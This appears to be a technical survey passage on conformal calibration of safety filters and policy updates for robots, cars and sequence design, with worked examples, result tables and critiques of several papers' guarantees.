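For example, suppose the safe policy takes the main road on 80 per cent of trips, an alley on 10 per cent and a bypass on 10 per cent. The new policy takes them on 10, 20 and 70 per cent. The crash rate is 1 per cent on the main road, 20 per cent in the alley and zero on the bypass. The safe policy then crashes on 2.8 per cent of trips and the new policy on 4.1 per cent, but the blend at $\beta = 2$ crashes on 8.2 per cent, because it uses the alley on 40 per cent of trips. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the search would stop before $\beta$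 reached 2 and never get to the new policy, although that policy's crash rate is within the tolerance.

The proof relies on this early stop. As in the original proof for conformal risk control, imagine that the designer knew the next case and ran the search on all the cases together. The expected loss is at most $\alpha$ at the resulting cap and at every fixed lower one, because the search has checked them all. The real search assumes the worst about the next case, so it never picks a higher cap than the imagined one. But its choice depends slightly on which case is missing from the calibration data, so it is not a fixed cap. The theorem adds a term for this dependence:

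$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the average relative change in the chosen cap when one case replaces another in the calibration data. If that change averages 1 per cent and the loss is 0 or 1, the guarantee for a 5 per cent tolerance loosens to 5.95 per cent. As with the total variation bound, the added term matters most for strict targets, so these need a very stable search as well as a lot of data.

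The theorem also requires the policy to change smoothly with the cap, which the capping formula ensures. If $\beta$ rises by 1 per cent, each capped value rises by at most 1 per cent, and so does their total. The probability of any action therefore changes by at most about 1 per cent.

### When a threshold changes the loss

Prinster and colleagues use the same search for ordinary thresholds whose loss can rise with caution. The designer starts from the most cautious setting and stops before the first one at which the adjusted average loss exceeds $\alpha$. The expected loss is then at most $\alpha + K\varepsilon$, where $K$ limits how fast the loss can change with the setting and $\varepsilon$ is now the average absolute change in the chosen setting. This stability condition is generally weaker than the leave-one-out condition in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. If $K$ is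 known, the designer can lower the target to offset $K\varepsilon$.

A counterexample shows why the extra term is necessary. It has three cases, two for calibration and one new. The target average loss is 10 per cent, and the largest possible loss is 15 per cent.

| Setting | Loss in case A | Loss in case B | Loss in case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldest | 15% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Bold | 7.5% | 15% | 0 |
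| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 15% |
| Safest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule accepts a setting if the two calibration losses sum to at most 15 per cent at that setting and at every more cautious one. If A is the new case, the rule picks the boldest setting, where A's loss is 15 per cent. If B is new, it picks the bold setting, and if C is new, the cautious one. Whichever case is new, its loss is the largest possible, 15 per cent, so the expected loss is also 15 per cent.

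They tested the rule on answers to medical questions. A filter dropped claims with low confidence scores, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. A stricter filter can raise this share. Averaged over 25 random splits, the share stayed at or below every target, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as the other methods tested. The theorem does not directly cover this loss, because the share jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim's score, so no finite $K$ exists.

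### Tests of the capped policies

In one test of policy control, Prinster and colleagues used active learning, in which a model selects the examples to be labelled. The data covered a robot arm, the noise of wing sections and people's use of healthcare. The model tended to select examples for which its predictions were most uncertain, and an artificial constraint made these the most likely to be infeasible. The capped policy kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target of 20 per cent while its prediction error fell. In some cases its error ended up lower than that of the uncapped policy, probably because fewer of its choices were infeasible.

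The researchers also ran a harder test on a synthetic problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32, and many sequences were infeasible. The researchers trained the safe policy on improvements found by a genetic algorithm, then trained the model further on its own results in each round. Without a cap, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose to over 80 per cent. With the cap, the share followed the chosen tolerance, and the sequences still improved. Tolerances above 60 per cent gave slightly better sequences than no cap at all. This result is useful for a laboratory that wants fewer failed experiments, but it provides little evidence about tolerances of 1 per cent or less.

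A third test compared a standard method for constrained optimisation with and without the cap, on a two-dimensional search problem with a tolerance of 40 per cent. At all three settings for how randomly the method samples, the uncapped method violated the constraint far more often than the tolerance allowed. The capped version stayed well below the tolerance and found solutions of similar or better quality.

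The algorithm used to get these results approximates the one in the theorem. After several rounds, the data come from several policies and the exact weights take too long to compute, so the practical version treats all the earlier policies as one mixture. It also estimates $\psi_\beta$ from samples and uses the largest weight in a sample instead of the largest possible weight. The sample maximum can only be too low, which makes the search less cautious.

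### From single choices to whole drives

Conformal policy control needs the exact probability of every action under both policies. Many learned controllers add random noise of a known size to their commands, so these probabilities can be computed, but a deterministic controller has no such probabilities to compare. The safety filter's threshold can't replace $\beta$, because moving the threshold past an action's score changes the chance of accepting that action from 0 to 1 at once, and the theorem requires a gradual change.

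A more serious obstacle is that the theorem assumes a stable distribution of situations. A stream of medical questions may be stable, because the answer given to one patient hardly affects what the next patient asks. But a car's steering determines which situations it meets next, so capping the increase in each command's probability does not keep the distribution stable. The increases can also compound over many steps. If every command can become 1.1 times as likely, a sequence of 100 commands can become almost 14,000 times as likely.

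The assumption can hold again if we treat a whole drive as one action and its starting state as the situation. But weighting whole drives leaves very little usable data when the drives are long. Rejection sampling is also difficult, because it may have to discard a complete drive before the car carries it out. A language model can write a whole sequence and discard it before anyone acts on it, but a car would have to plan all its commands in advance or draw complete drives in an accurate simulator.

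The bound also limits the rate of violations per action or per drive, averaged over situations and calibration sets, not the safety critic's miss rate. A policy that rarely proposes hazardous actions could meet the bound even if its critic missed all of them.

### A margin for the largest effect of an update

Any finite cap on the ratio of probabilities rules out a deterministic controller that steers slightly differently from its predecessor, even if the change hardly affects anyone else on the road. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) limits the effect of a policy change instead.

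In the main example, a car plans its whole path in advance, using a prediction of where a pedestrian will walk. The nonconformity score of a run is the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. The car adds a margin $r$ to the minimum distance it must keep from the predicted path. After each policy update, the car makes a batch of runs, and the designer computes a quantile $q$ of their scores so that at least 90 per cent of runs under the current policy score below $q$. The next policy will make the pedestrian behave differently, so $q$ alone may be too small a margin for it.

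To allow for this, they use adversarially robust conformal prediction, a 2022 method by Gendler, Weng, Daniel and Romano for data that an opponent may alter by a limited amount. Here the policy update is the opponent. Take one run under the old policy and imagine it again under the new one, with the same starting state and the same intentions in the pedestrian's mind. If the update can change the score by at most $M$, then

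$$s_{\text{new}} \le s_{\text{old}} + M$$

Whenever the old score is at most $q$, the new one is at most $q+M$. At least 90 per cent of new runs therefore stay within $q+M$, and the new margin $r'$ must satisfy

$$r' \ge q + M$$

The size of $M$ depends on how much the commands change. If $C$ is the largest change in score per unit of change in the commands, then $M = C\,\lVert\pi_{r'}-\pi_r\rVert$, where the double bars stand for the largest difference between old and new commands. This makes the rule circular, because the new commands depend on the new margin. The designer can try values of $r'$ until one satisfies the rule. If a change of one unit in the margin changes the commands by at most $L$, there is also a direct solution. With $\kappa = CL$, it is enough that

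$$r' \ge q + \kappa\,|r'-r|$$

and for $\kappa < 1$ the smallest margin that satisfies this is

$$r' = \frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}\ \text{ if } q\le r, \qquad r' = \frac{q-\kappa r}{1-\kappa}\ \text{ if } q>r$$

Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.2 and the old margin is 1 metre. If the new quantile is 0.8, the margin shrinks only to 0.83, because shrinking it by 0.17 may increase the errors by up to 0.03. If the quantile is 1.2, the margin grows to 1.25, because the larger margin may increase the errors by up to 0.05. If $\kappa$ is 1 or more and the quantile exceeds the old margin, there is no solution, because each increase in the margin may raise the errors by at least as much.

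Repeated updates bring the margin close to a stable value if $\kappa$ is below one third. Apart from sampling error, each update multiplies the distance to that value by at most $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$. This bound is 0.5 for $\kappa = 0.2$ and 3 for $\kappa = 0.6$. Above one third, the guarantee still holds for each update, but the proof no longer shows that the margin settles.

The guarantee holds with a stated confidence for the calibration runs actually drawn, and this requires many runs. For a target of 90 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, the formula uses the 939th smallest of 1,000 scores. For a target of 99 per cent, it needs almost 15,000 runs after every update. The exact binomial calculation needs only 299, with $q$ set to the largest score, and a designer could use it here without changing the rest of the argument. The 95 per cent confidence applies to each update separately, so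 the permitted chances of error add up to 100 per cent after 20 updates.

### Pedestrians, quadcopters and a maze

In the simulated test with a pedestrian, the predictor assumed that the pedestrian walked straight on, but the pedestrian moved away from the car. The car made 1,000 calibration runs of 50 steps after each update. Its margin shrank from a large starting value to about 0.78, and coverage, the share of runs within the margin, stayed at the 90 per cent target. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated without the extra term $M$, coverage fell to almost zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the margin had settled. When they kept the first quantile throughout, the margin stayed near 0.54 and coverage was again close to zero.

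They also simulated a quadcopter that flew among five others. With 200 runs per update, the margin fell from 8 metres to 3.8 metres after one update and to about 1 metre after five. The quadcopter's reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.7, and coverage stayed above 90 per cent. There were no collisions, but the simpler rules also produced none. The other quadcopters had all learned to avoid collisions, so the policy change had little effect on their behaviour. The margin also settled with $\kappa$ set to 0.6, although the proof does not predict this at that value.

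A follow-up by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues applies the method to filters based on control barrier functions, the kind of filter that becomes unsafe in their reversed-sign counterexample. It also covers control Lyapunov functions, which do for stability what barrier functions do for safety. The score is now the largest error of the filter's model during a run, and the runs differ only in their starting states. Unlike the pedestrian method, this version does not need a safe first margin. The table gives the results after the last update. Both tests had a coverage target of 90 per cent.

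| Test and rule | Final margin | Runs with errors within the margin | Safe or stable runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, no margin | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Maze, calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Maze, recalibrated without $M$ | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Maze, recalibrated with $M$ | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Pendulum, no margin | 0 | 0% | 36% |
| Pendulum, calibrated once | 0.5271 | 98% | 100% |
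| Pendulum, recalibrated without $M$ | 0.5272 | 99% | 100% |
| Pendulum, recalibrated with $M$ | 0.5282 | 100% | 100% |

Having a margin greatly improved safety in both tests. The extra term for the policy change had no effect on safety, but it was needed to reach the coverage target in the maze. The final margin there was only 6 per cent larger than after a single calibration.

### How large the constant gets

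The constant $C$ comes from Lipschitz assumptions, which limit how fast one quantity can change with another. In the pedestrian method, they limit how strongly the car's next position depends on its present position and command, and how strongly the pedestrian's next position depends on the car and on the pedestrian's present position. The paper combines these limits into

$$C = (L_{yx}A + L_{yu})\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L_{yy}^{\,t}$$

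$A$ is the largest shift in the car's path per unit of change in its commands, and $L_{yx}$ and $L_{yu}$ measure how sensitive the pedestrian is to the car's position and command. $L_{yy}$ is the factor by which a shift in the pedestrian's position can grow in one step. If $L_{yy}$ is above 1, the constant grows exponentially with the number of steps $T$.

With the settings of the pedestrian test, the largest growth factor per step is about 1.076 if the car and the pedestrian never come closer than the required 0.8 units. Over 50 steps this compounds to a factor of 39, and $C$ comes to about 190. Widening the margin by one unit can force the car's path to move by a full unit somewhere. In a 5-second drive, this means changing some command by at least 0.2 units per second, so $L$ is at least 0.2 and $\kappa$ is at least 38, whereas the direct solution requires $\kappa$ below 1.

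A usable $\kappa$ must therefore come from measurements. For the pendulum and maze experiments, values of 0.8 and 0.3 are simply listed among the settings. In the maze, the exponential term in the formula is at least $e^{0.6\times12}$, or about 1,300, because the ordinary controller has a gain of 0.6 and each run lasts 12 units of time. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the constant can be too conservative over long runs and suggest estimating it from calibration data. If the estimate exceeds the true constant with a stated confidence, the guarantee still holds, but with lower overall confidence. However, a sample of runs can miss rare situations in which a small change has a large effect, such as when a pedestrian steps into the road only if the car slows down.

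The planner's output may change just as abruptly. A car that passes an obstacle on the left may switch to the right when its margin grows by a centimetre, so no finite $L$ exists. The paper proves that $L$ is finite for planning problems that are convex and have a single well-behaved solution. But keeping a distance from a pedestrian is not a convex constraint, because there is an unsafe position between two safe ones on opposite sides of the pedestrian.

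### What a learned critic would need

None of these experiments used a learned critic to judge the actions of a robot or a vehicle. The margin method could in principle be adapted to a critic that outputs a Hamilton-Jacobi value. The error would be the learned value minus the value the backup policy achieves, as in Tabbara and colleagues' calibration, and a drive's score would be its largest error. The filter would subtract the margin $r$ from every learned value. Every drive has such a score, whereas a score based only on hazards would be undefined for a drive that has no hazards under the old policy but some under the new one.

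The filter would have to change. An ordinary filter rejects an action with a learned value of 0.9 when the margin is 1 and accepts it when the margin is 0.8. Lowering the margin can therefore make the command jump from a swerve to straight ahead, so the policy has no finite $L$. A filter that moves gradually from the task policy's command to the backup policy's would avoid the jump, much as a control-barrier filter adjusts a command only as much as necessary. The designer would also need limits on how fast the critic's output and the backup policy's achieved value change from state to state.

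Retraining the task policy adds another change. Let $d$ be $C$ times the largest difference in commands that retraining causes at a fixed margin. If the retrained policy reacts to the margin no more strongly than the old one, the rule becomes

$$r' \ge q + d + \kappa\,|r'-r|$$

With $\kappa = 0.2$, an old margin of 1 and a quantile of 0.8, a small update with $d = 0.1$ allows the margin to shrink to 0.92. A larger update with $d = 0.3$ requires a margin of 1.125, even though the measured errors have fallen. The designer could therefore choose the size of the training step based on how much extra caution is acceptable in the filter.

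Each update would still require fresh calibration. Finding the largest error in a 50-step drive means running the backup policy from all 50 states, so 200 drives require 10,000 backup runs. That is feasible in a simulator but hardly on a road. The backup policy would also have to stay fixed, because the rule doesn't account for changes in the values that policy achieves.

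## Adjusting the threshold online

Online adjustment makes the filter stricter after each observed error and slightly looser after each step without one. Unlike the margin method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, it doesn't need new calibration runs after every policy update or a limit on how much the update can change the errors. Its guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one shaped by the filter's own decisions. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual conformal one, because it holds only on average over the whole sequence.

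### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced the fixed error level $\alpha$ of split conformal calibration with a level $\alpha_t$ that changes at every step. The threshold $q_t$ is the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past nonconformity scores. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the new score exceeds $q_t$ and 0 otherwise. The update is

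$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, each error lowers the level by 0.04 and each step without an error raises it by 0.01. The level therefore stays about the same only if one step in five is an error. A lower level means a higher quantile, and so more caution.

The proof that the error rate approaches the target takes only a few lines. If the level is below 0, the threshold is infinite and an error is impossible, so the level rises on the next step. If it is above 1, the threshold is minus infinity and an error is certain, so the level falls. A single update moves the level by less than $\eta$, so it always stays between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$. Adding up the first $T$ updates and rearranging gives

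$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\eta T}$$

The numerator is bounded and the denominator keeps growing, so the difference shrinks to zero. After $T$ steps,

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\eta}{\eta T}$$

With a target and starting level of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, this allows the error rate to deviate from the target by up to 0.17 after 100 steps and 0.017 after 1,000. The rate can fall further below the target than it can rise above it. Each error in excess of the target number lowers the level by 0.05, and the level cannot fall below −0.05, so there can never be more than five excess errors. The error rate is therefore at most 0.25 after 100 steps and 0.205 after 1,000.

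The proof requires no assumption about where the data come from, so the bound still holds even if the task policy retrains, the threshold changes which states the car visits, and other drivers react to the car. This solves the problem of circular dependence between threshold and data, but only for the long-run average.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on predictions of stock market volatility, with a target error rate of 10 per cent and a step size of 0.005. Intervals with a fixed level failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive intervals kept their two-year average error rate close to the target. The bound can't explain this, because with a step size this small it allows a deviation of 0.14 from the target after five years of trading days.

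### Step sizes and later variants

The bound tightens as the step size grows, but large steps make the method behave badly. With a step size of 2, the allowed deviation after 100 steps is only 0.014. But a single error then takes the level from 0.2 to −1.4, and the threshold stays infinite for the next four steps regardless of the data. If no errors occur, the level climbs from 0.2 to 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, where an error is certain. Such a filter would alternate between refusing everything and accepting everything, even though its average error rate would be almost exactly on target.

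Small constant steps only make such extremes rarer. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, studied a variant that moves the threshold directly:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta_t\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha)$$

With a constant step size, the chance of an error is provably 0 at infinitely many steps and 1 at infinitely many others, even if all the data are independent draws from a single distribution. On such data, the threshold converges to the correct quantile if the steps shrink slightly faster than $1/\sqrt t$. Shrinking steps react slowly to a new policy, however, so the theory also lets the designer return to a larger step when the data seem to have shifted. The average error rate still converges if these resets are rare enough.

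The direct update, called quantile tracking, is the core of conformal PID control (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023), which also reacts to the running total of past errors and can include a forecast of the next score. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), Zhao, Simmons and colleagues prefer quantile tracking for robots because adaptive conformal inference tends to produce infinite intervals after a series of errors. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès's own follow-up, uses several step sizes at once, so the designer does not have to choose one.

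### Adaptive Conformal Filtering

Huriot and colleagues built a safety filter on adaptive conformal inference, which they call Adaptive Conformal Filtering. A world model turns each camera image into a code $y_t$. The critic $Q(y,u)$ estimates the discounted Hamilton-Jacobi value of taking action $u$, and $V(y)$ is its value for a state. The distance to the nearest obstacle is $h_t$. At each time step, the filter does the following:

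1. It executes the chosen action $u_t$, encodes the new image as $y_{t+1}$ and computes the target $R_t = (1-\gamma)h_t + \gamma\min\{h_t, V(y_{t+1})\}$.
2. It computes the critic's overestimate, $\max\{0,\ Q(y_t,u_t)-R_t\}$, and records an error if this exceeds $q_t$.
3. It updates the level $\alpha_{t+1}$ with the rule of Gibbs and Candès.
4. It adds the overestimate to the history and sets $q_{t+1}$ to the $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ quantile of all $n$ overestimates so far. If the level is below $1/(n+1)$, $q_{t+1}$ is infinite. If the level is above 1, $q_{t+1}$ is zero.
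5. It accepts the task policy's next action if $Q \ge q_{t+1} + \gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)h_{t+1}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest safety value the designer wants to allow. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

The last two terms of the threshold allow for the discount. The target $R_t$ is at most $(1-\gamma)h_t + \gamma V(y_{t+1})$, so if it is at least $\gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)h_t$, the next state has a value of at least $\varepsilon$. Suppose the car is 10 units from an obstacle ($h_t = 10$), the discount $\gamma$ is 0.98, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $q$ is 0.5. The threshold is then 0.5 + 0.098 + 0.2, or about 0.8. An action with a score of 3 passes, and unless this step turns out to be an error, the next state's value will be at least (3 − 0.5 − 0.2)/0.98, or about 2.35.

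The fourth step differs from the original method, and the difference can delay the filter's response. In the original, a level above 1 makes an error certain, which brings the level back down. Here, a level above 1 only sets $q$ to zero, and an error still requires an overestimate. If the critic does not overestimate for 1,000 steps, the level rises from 0.2 to 10.2. If the critic then starts to overestimate under a new policy, it takes 230 errors to bring the level back to 1, and $q$ stays at zero until then. The upper bound on the error rate still holds, because it depends only on how far the level can fall. Capping the level at 1 would remove the delay without weakening that bound.

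### Results in two simulated car tasks

In the first test, a simulated car had to reach a goal five times while its task policy ignored two obstacles. Huriot and colleagues trained the critic at constant speed with exact steering, then added random disturbances that could stop the car, double its speed, or change its steering by up to one full command in either direction. The target error rate was 20 per cent and the step size was 0.05. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each. A step counts as unsafe if the critic's value for the state is 0.1 or less.

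| Dynamics | Unsafe steps, no filter | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, adaptive | Backup steps, fixed threshold | Backup steps, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

Every run reached the goal five times, so the extra caution did little to hinder the task. The second test, CarGoal from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, was harder. A car with two driven front wheels had to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles, using only camera images. Here a step counts as unsafe if the critic's value is negative. The results are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

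| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the backup policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, target 50% | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, target 40% | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| Adaptive, target 30% | 40.2 | 420.1 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive, target 20% | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, target 10% | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

At the strictest setting, the adaptive filter cut unsafe steps from 140.1 to 19.9, and goals reached fell from 1.16 to 0.80. The number of goals showed no clear trend across settings, so some of that drop may be chance. The car reached almost six goals without a filter, so most of the loss in performance came from using any filter at all.

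The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation. The fixed filter accepts an action if its score is at least $\varepsilon$, while the adaptive filter's threshold is higher whenever the obstacle is more than $\varepsilon$ away, even when $q$ is zero. At a distance of 10 units in the first test, the fixed threshold would be 0.1 and the adaptive one about 0.3. A fixed filter with a higher threshold might have produced some of the same improvement. But in CarGoal the two filters used the backup policy about equally often, which suggests that the adaptive filter did better mainly by intervening at more suitable moments.

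### An error signal from the critic itself

The filter compares the critic's score for an action with a target that depends on the critic's value for the next state, so it never measures whether the car was in danger. If the score and the value are wrong in the same way, the filter records no error. For example, if a critic has learned the discounted value perfectly, its scores match their targets at every step, and the filter would record no errors while the car on the ice slides to the wall.

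Small errors can also add up to a large one that the filter does not measure. If the critic overestimates its target by 0.1 at every step, the filter sets $q$ based on errors of 0.1. But each target already includes the overestimate from the next step. With a discount of 0.98, the critic can therefore overestimate the discounted value by as much as 0.1/0.02 = 5, which is fifty times the error the filter measures.

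The counts of unsafe steps have the same weakness, because they come from the same critic and not from collisions with obstacles. A filter that picks actions with high critic values will do well on such a count. In CarGoal, the critic's training data came from the unfiltered task policy, and Huriot and colleagues expect the critic to be wrong in some states that the filtered car reaches. They describe their guarantee as soft and do not claim that the backup policy is safe. They assume that the critic's observed errors tend to increase when the car is in more danger, which is plausible for disturbances to speed or steering. The experiments would be more convincing with collision counts as well.

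The guarantee doesn't explain the low counts either. With a target of 50 per cent, it allows about 500 errors in 1,000 steps, but the filter had only 54.1 unsafe steps. An error means only that the critic overestimated its target by more than $q$, and the next state's value may still be far above zero.

### Errors while the task policy is in control

The guaranteed average includes the steps on which the backup policy acts. Suppose the task policy acts on a fraction $f$ of the steps. In the long run, errors make up at most a share $\alpha$ of all steps, and they could all occur while the task policy is in control. The error rate on the task policy's steps is therefore only guaranteed to be at most

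$$\frac{\alpha}{f}$$

If the target error rate is 10 per cent and the task policy acts on 200 of 1,000 steps, 100 of those 200 could be errors. If the task policy acts on a tenth of the steps or fewer, all of them could be errors without violating the bound.

A corollary in the paper is stronger than this. Its first part, that task actions leading to a value below $\varepsilon$ make up at most a share $\alpha$ of the whole history, is correct. Its second part, that at least $1-\alpha$ of the task policy's own steps meet the constraint, would follow only if the task policy acted on every step. The difference is small in the first test, where the task policy acted on about 96 per cent of the steps, so a 20 per cent target becomes 21 per cent of the policy's own steps. In CarGoal it acted on only 54 per cent of the steps at the strictest setting, so the 10 per cent target becomes about 19 per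 cent. The 50 per cent target becomes 89 per cent.

Errors may well concentrate on the steps where the task policy acts. Whenever $q$ is infinite, the backup policy acts and the filter cannot record an error, however dangerous the state. These steps lower the average error rate, which allows more errors once the task policy resumes control.

### Violations that cannot be averaged away

A long-run average is a sensible target if each error does limited damage and the system keeps running. But a crash usually ends the drive, so no later steps can bring the average back down. Zhao and colleagues also note that their own method's guarantee is for the long run, while most robot deployments are short.

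The method also needs errors to learn. Huriot and colleagues say that early violations are the feedback that makes their filter more conservative. This is acceptable if a violation is a low score from the critic, but not if it is a collision. With a target and starting level of one in 1,000 and a step size of 0.05, the bound allows two errors in 1,000 steps, so if an error were a crash, the guarantee could hold even when a crash ended the drive.

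A fleet operator could instead treat each drive as one step and update the threshold after it. With the same settings, the bound would allow up to 11 crashes in 10,000 drives. This guarantee is meaningful to the operator, but it holds only if no drive can end in a crash when the filter is at its strictest, and whether that is true depends on the backup policy.

### Adjusting the decision directly

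Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same kind of update to the outcome of a decision instead of the error of a prediction. The planner has a setting $\lambda$, and higher values mean bolder decisions. After each step, it observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \ell_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the target average loss. For the proof to work, $\lambda$ must not fall without limit. An infinite conformal interval can't be wrong, but even the most cautious robot can be hit. They therefore assume that the system is "eventually safe". This means that there is a setting $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ such that, if the planner stays at or below it for $K$ steps, the average loss over those steps is at most the target, whatever else happens. The average loss after $t \ge K$ steps is then at most

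$$\alpha + \frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda_{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t}$$

provided the planner does not start far below the safe setting. If a safety filter used actual violations as the loss, $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ would be the setting that refuses everything, and the assumption would be that the backup policy can keep violations rare from any state the car reaches. If it can't, the threshold keeps getting stricter and the violations continue.

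The test used a recorded video of a crowded university crossing from the Stanford Drone Dataset. A simulated robot had to cross without hitting anyone, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 metres to the nearest person. The comparison method used adaptive conformal inference to put regions around pedestrians' predicted positions, and the planner avoided those regions. All the results come from the same scene, with the same start and goal.

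| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Average distance | Smallest distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | – | 8.6 s | 4.06 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Adaptive conformal regions | 0.1 | 24.7 s | 4.77 m | 0.79 m | Yes |
| Adjusted decisions | 50 | 20.0 s | 3.30 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Adjusted decisions | 100 | 17.4 s | 3.79 m | 1.14 m | No |
| Adjusted decisions | 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.60 m | 1.27 m | No |
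| Always cautious | – | Never | 6.29 m | 2.27 m | No |

Adjusting decisions was faster than avoiding conformal regions because the planner could ignore prediction errors about people who were not in the robot's way. The regions grew after any error, even one about someone far away, and could block the robot completely. Pedestrians then sometimes walked into the stationary robot.

Every planner in the table met the 2-metre average, including the one that ignored people and hit someone, so the average would have been a poor measure of safety even if the guarantee had been exact. Planners with larger step sizes avoided collisions because they reacted quickly when someone came close, and the bound doesn't account for that speed.

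The method better suits another of their tests, a simulated robot that picks items off a conveyor belt, because the robot observes every failed grasp and one failure does not prevent the next attempt. The method adjusted the belt's speed to keep failed grasps at or below 5 per cent. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps, the average failure rate never exceeded the target, and the robot picked up about as many items as one given the best speed for that target in advance. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) uses the same theory to tighten or relax the collision constraints of several robots as their prediction errors change.

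### Learning the dynamics at the same time

Online adjustment can also be used with reinforcement learning. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2025) simulates a robot that learns an unknown part of its own dynamics while avoiding a round obstacle. At each step, the robot predicts how a control barrier function will change, and adaptive conformal inference sets a margin for the prediction error. The feedback is more informative than in Adaptive Conformal Filtering because the robot measures its next state and computes the barrier function's true value from it.

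The experiment consisted of ten learning processes of 50 episodes each, with three different models of the dynamics, and was repeated for an inverted pendulum. The table gives the lowest value of the barrier function over all episodes, averaged over the ten processes. A negative value would be a violation.

| Model of the dynamics | Mobile robot | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.021 | 0.34 |
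| Random Fourier features | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| Quadrature Fourier features | 0.009 | 0.009 |

There were no violations, while in a comparison run without the conformal margin the robot hit the obstacle. Some of the safe runs came close to a collision. A value of 0.009 means the robot passed within 0.01 units of an obstacle with a radius of 0.6. Episodes within one learning process are not independent, so at 95 per cent confidence, ten processes without a violation show only that fewer than about 26 per cent of such processes would have one.

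The paper states as a theorem that the safety constraint holds with a probability of at least 95 per cent at each step, but adaptive conformal inference guarantees only that prediction errors exceed the margin on about 5 per cent of steps in the long run. In an episode of 300 steps, that would be about 15 steps, all of which could occur as the robot passes the obstacle.

### What a refused action would have done

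Another problem with using real outcomes as feedback is that they don't show whether a refused action was a hazard. Suppose a filter accepts 700 of 1,000 proposed actions, and 7 of the accepted actions turn out to be hazards. If 293 of the 300 refused actions were also hazards, the miss rate is 2.3 per cent. If none of them were, the miss rate is 100 per cent. The feedback is the same in both cases, so no update rule can hold the miss rate at a target using this feedback alone.

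Learning theory calls this kind of feedback apple tasting. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024), the learner sees the correct label only for the items it accepts. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) also lets the learner choose the order of the items. Most online conformal methods instead assume that the true label is available at every step, as *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) points out.

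Simple workarounds can make the filter too loose or too strict. If the filter counts every refusal as a step without an error, it loosens after each refusal, even when the refused action was truly hazardous. If it updates only after accepted actions, it can become so strict that it accepts nothing, and it then never gets the feedback it needs to loosen again.

Zhao and colleagues consider labels that arrive only some of the time. If the label at step $t$ arrives with probability $p_t$, their update is

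$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\eta_t}{p_t}\,(\text{err}_t-\alpha)$$

when the label arrives, and the threshold stays the same when it doesn't. At a probability of 0.1, each observed error counts ten times as much, which makes up for the nine that the method misses on average. Their theorem states the usual kind of bound on the error rate for every sequence. It can hold only on average over which labels arrive, because there is always some chance that none do. The probability must also be above zero, and for a refused action it is exactly zero.

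A filter could meet this condition by accepting a random 1 per cent of the actions it would otherwise refuse. But it would then let through 1 per cent of the hazards it had detected, which is too many if the target is one in 1,000. Testing refused actions in a simulator, or asking a person to judge them, avoids this danger if the simulator or the person is reliable.

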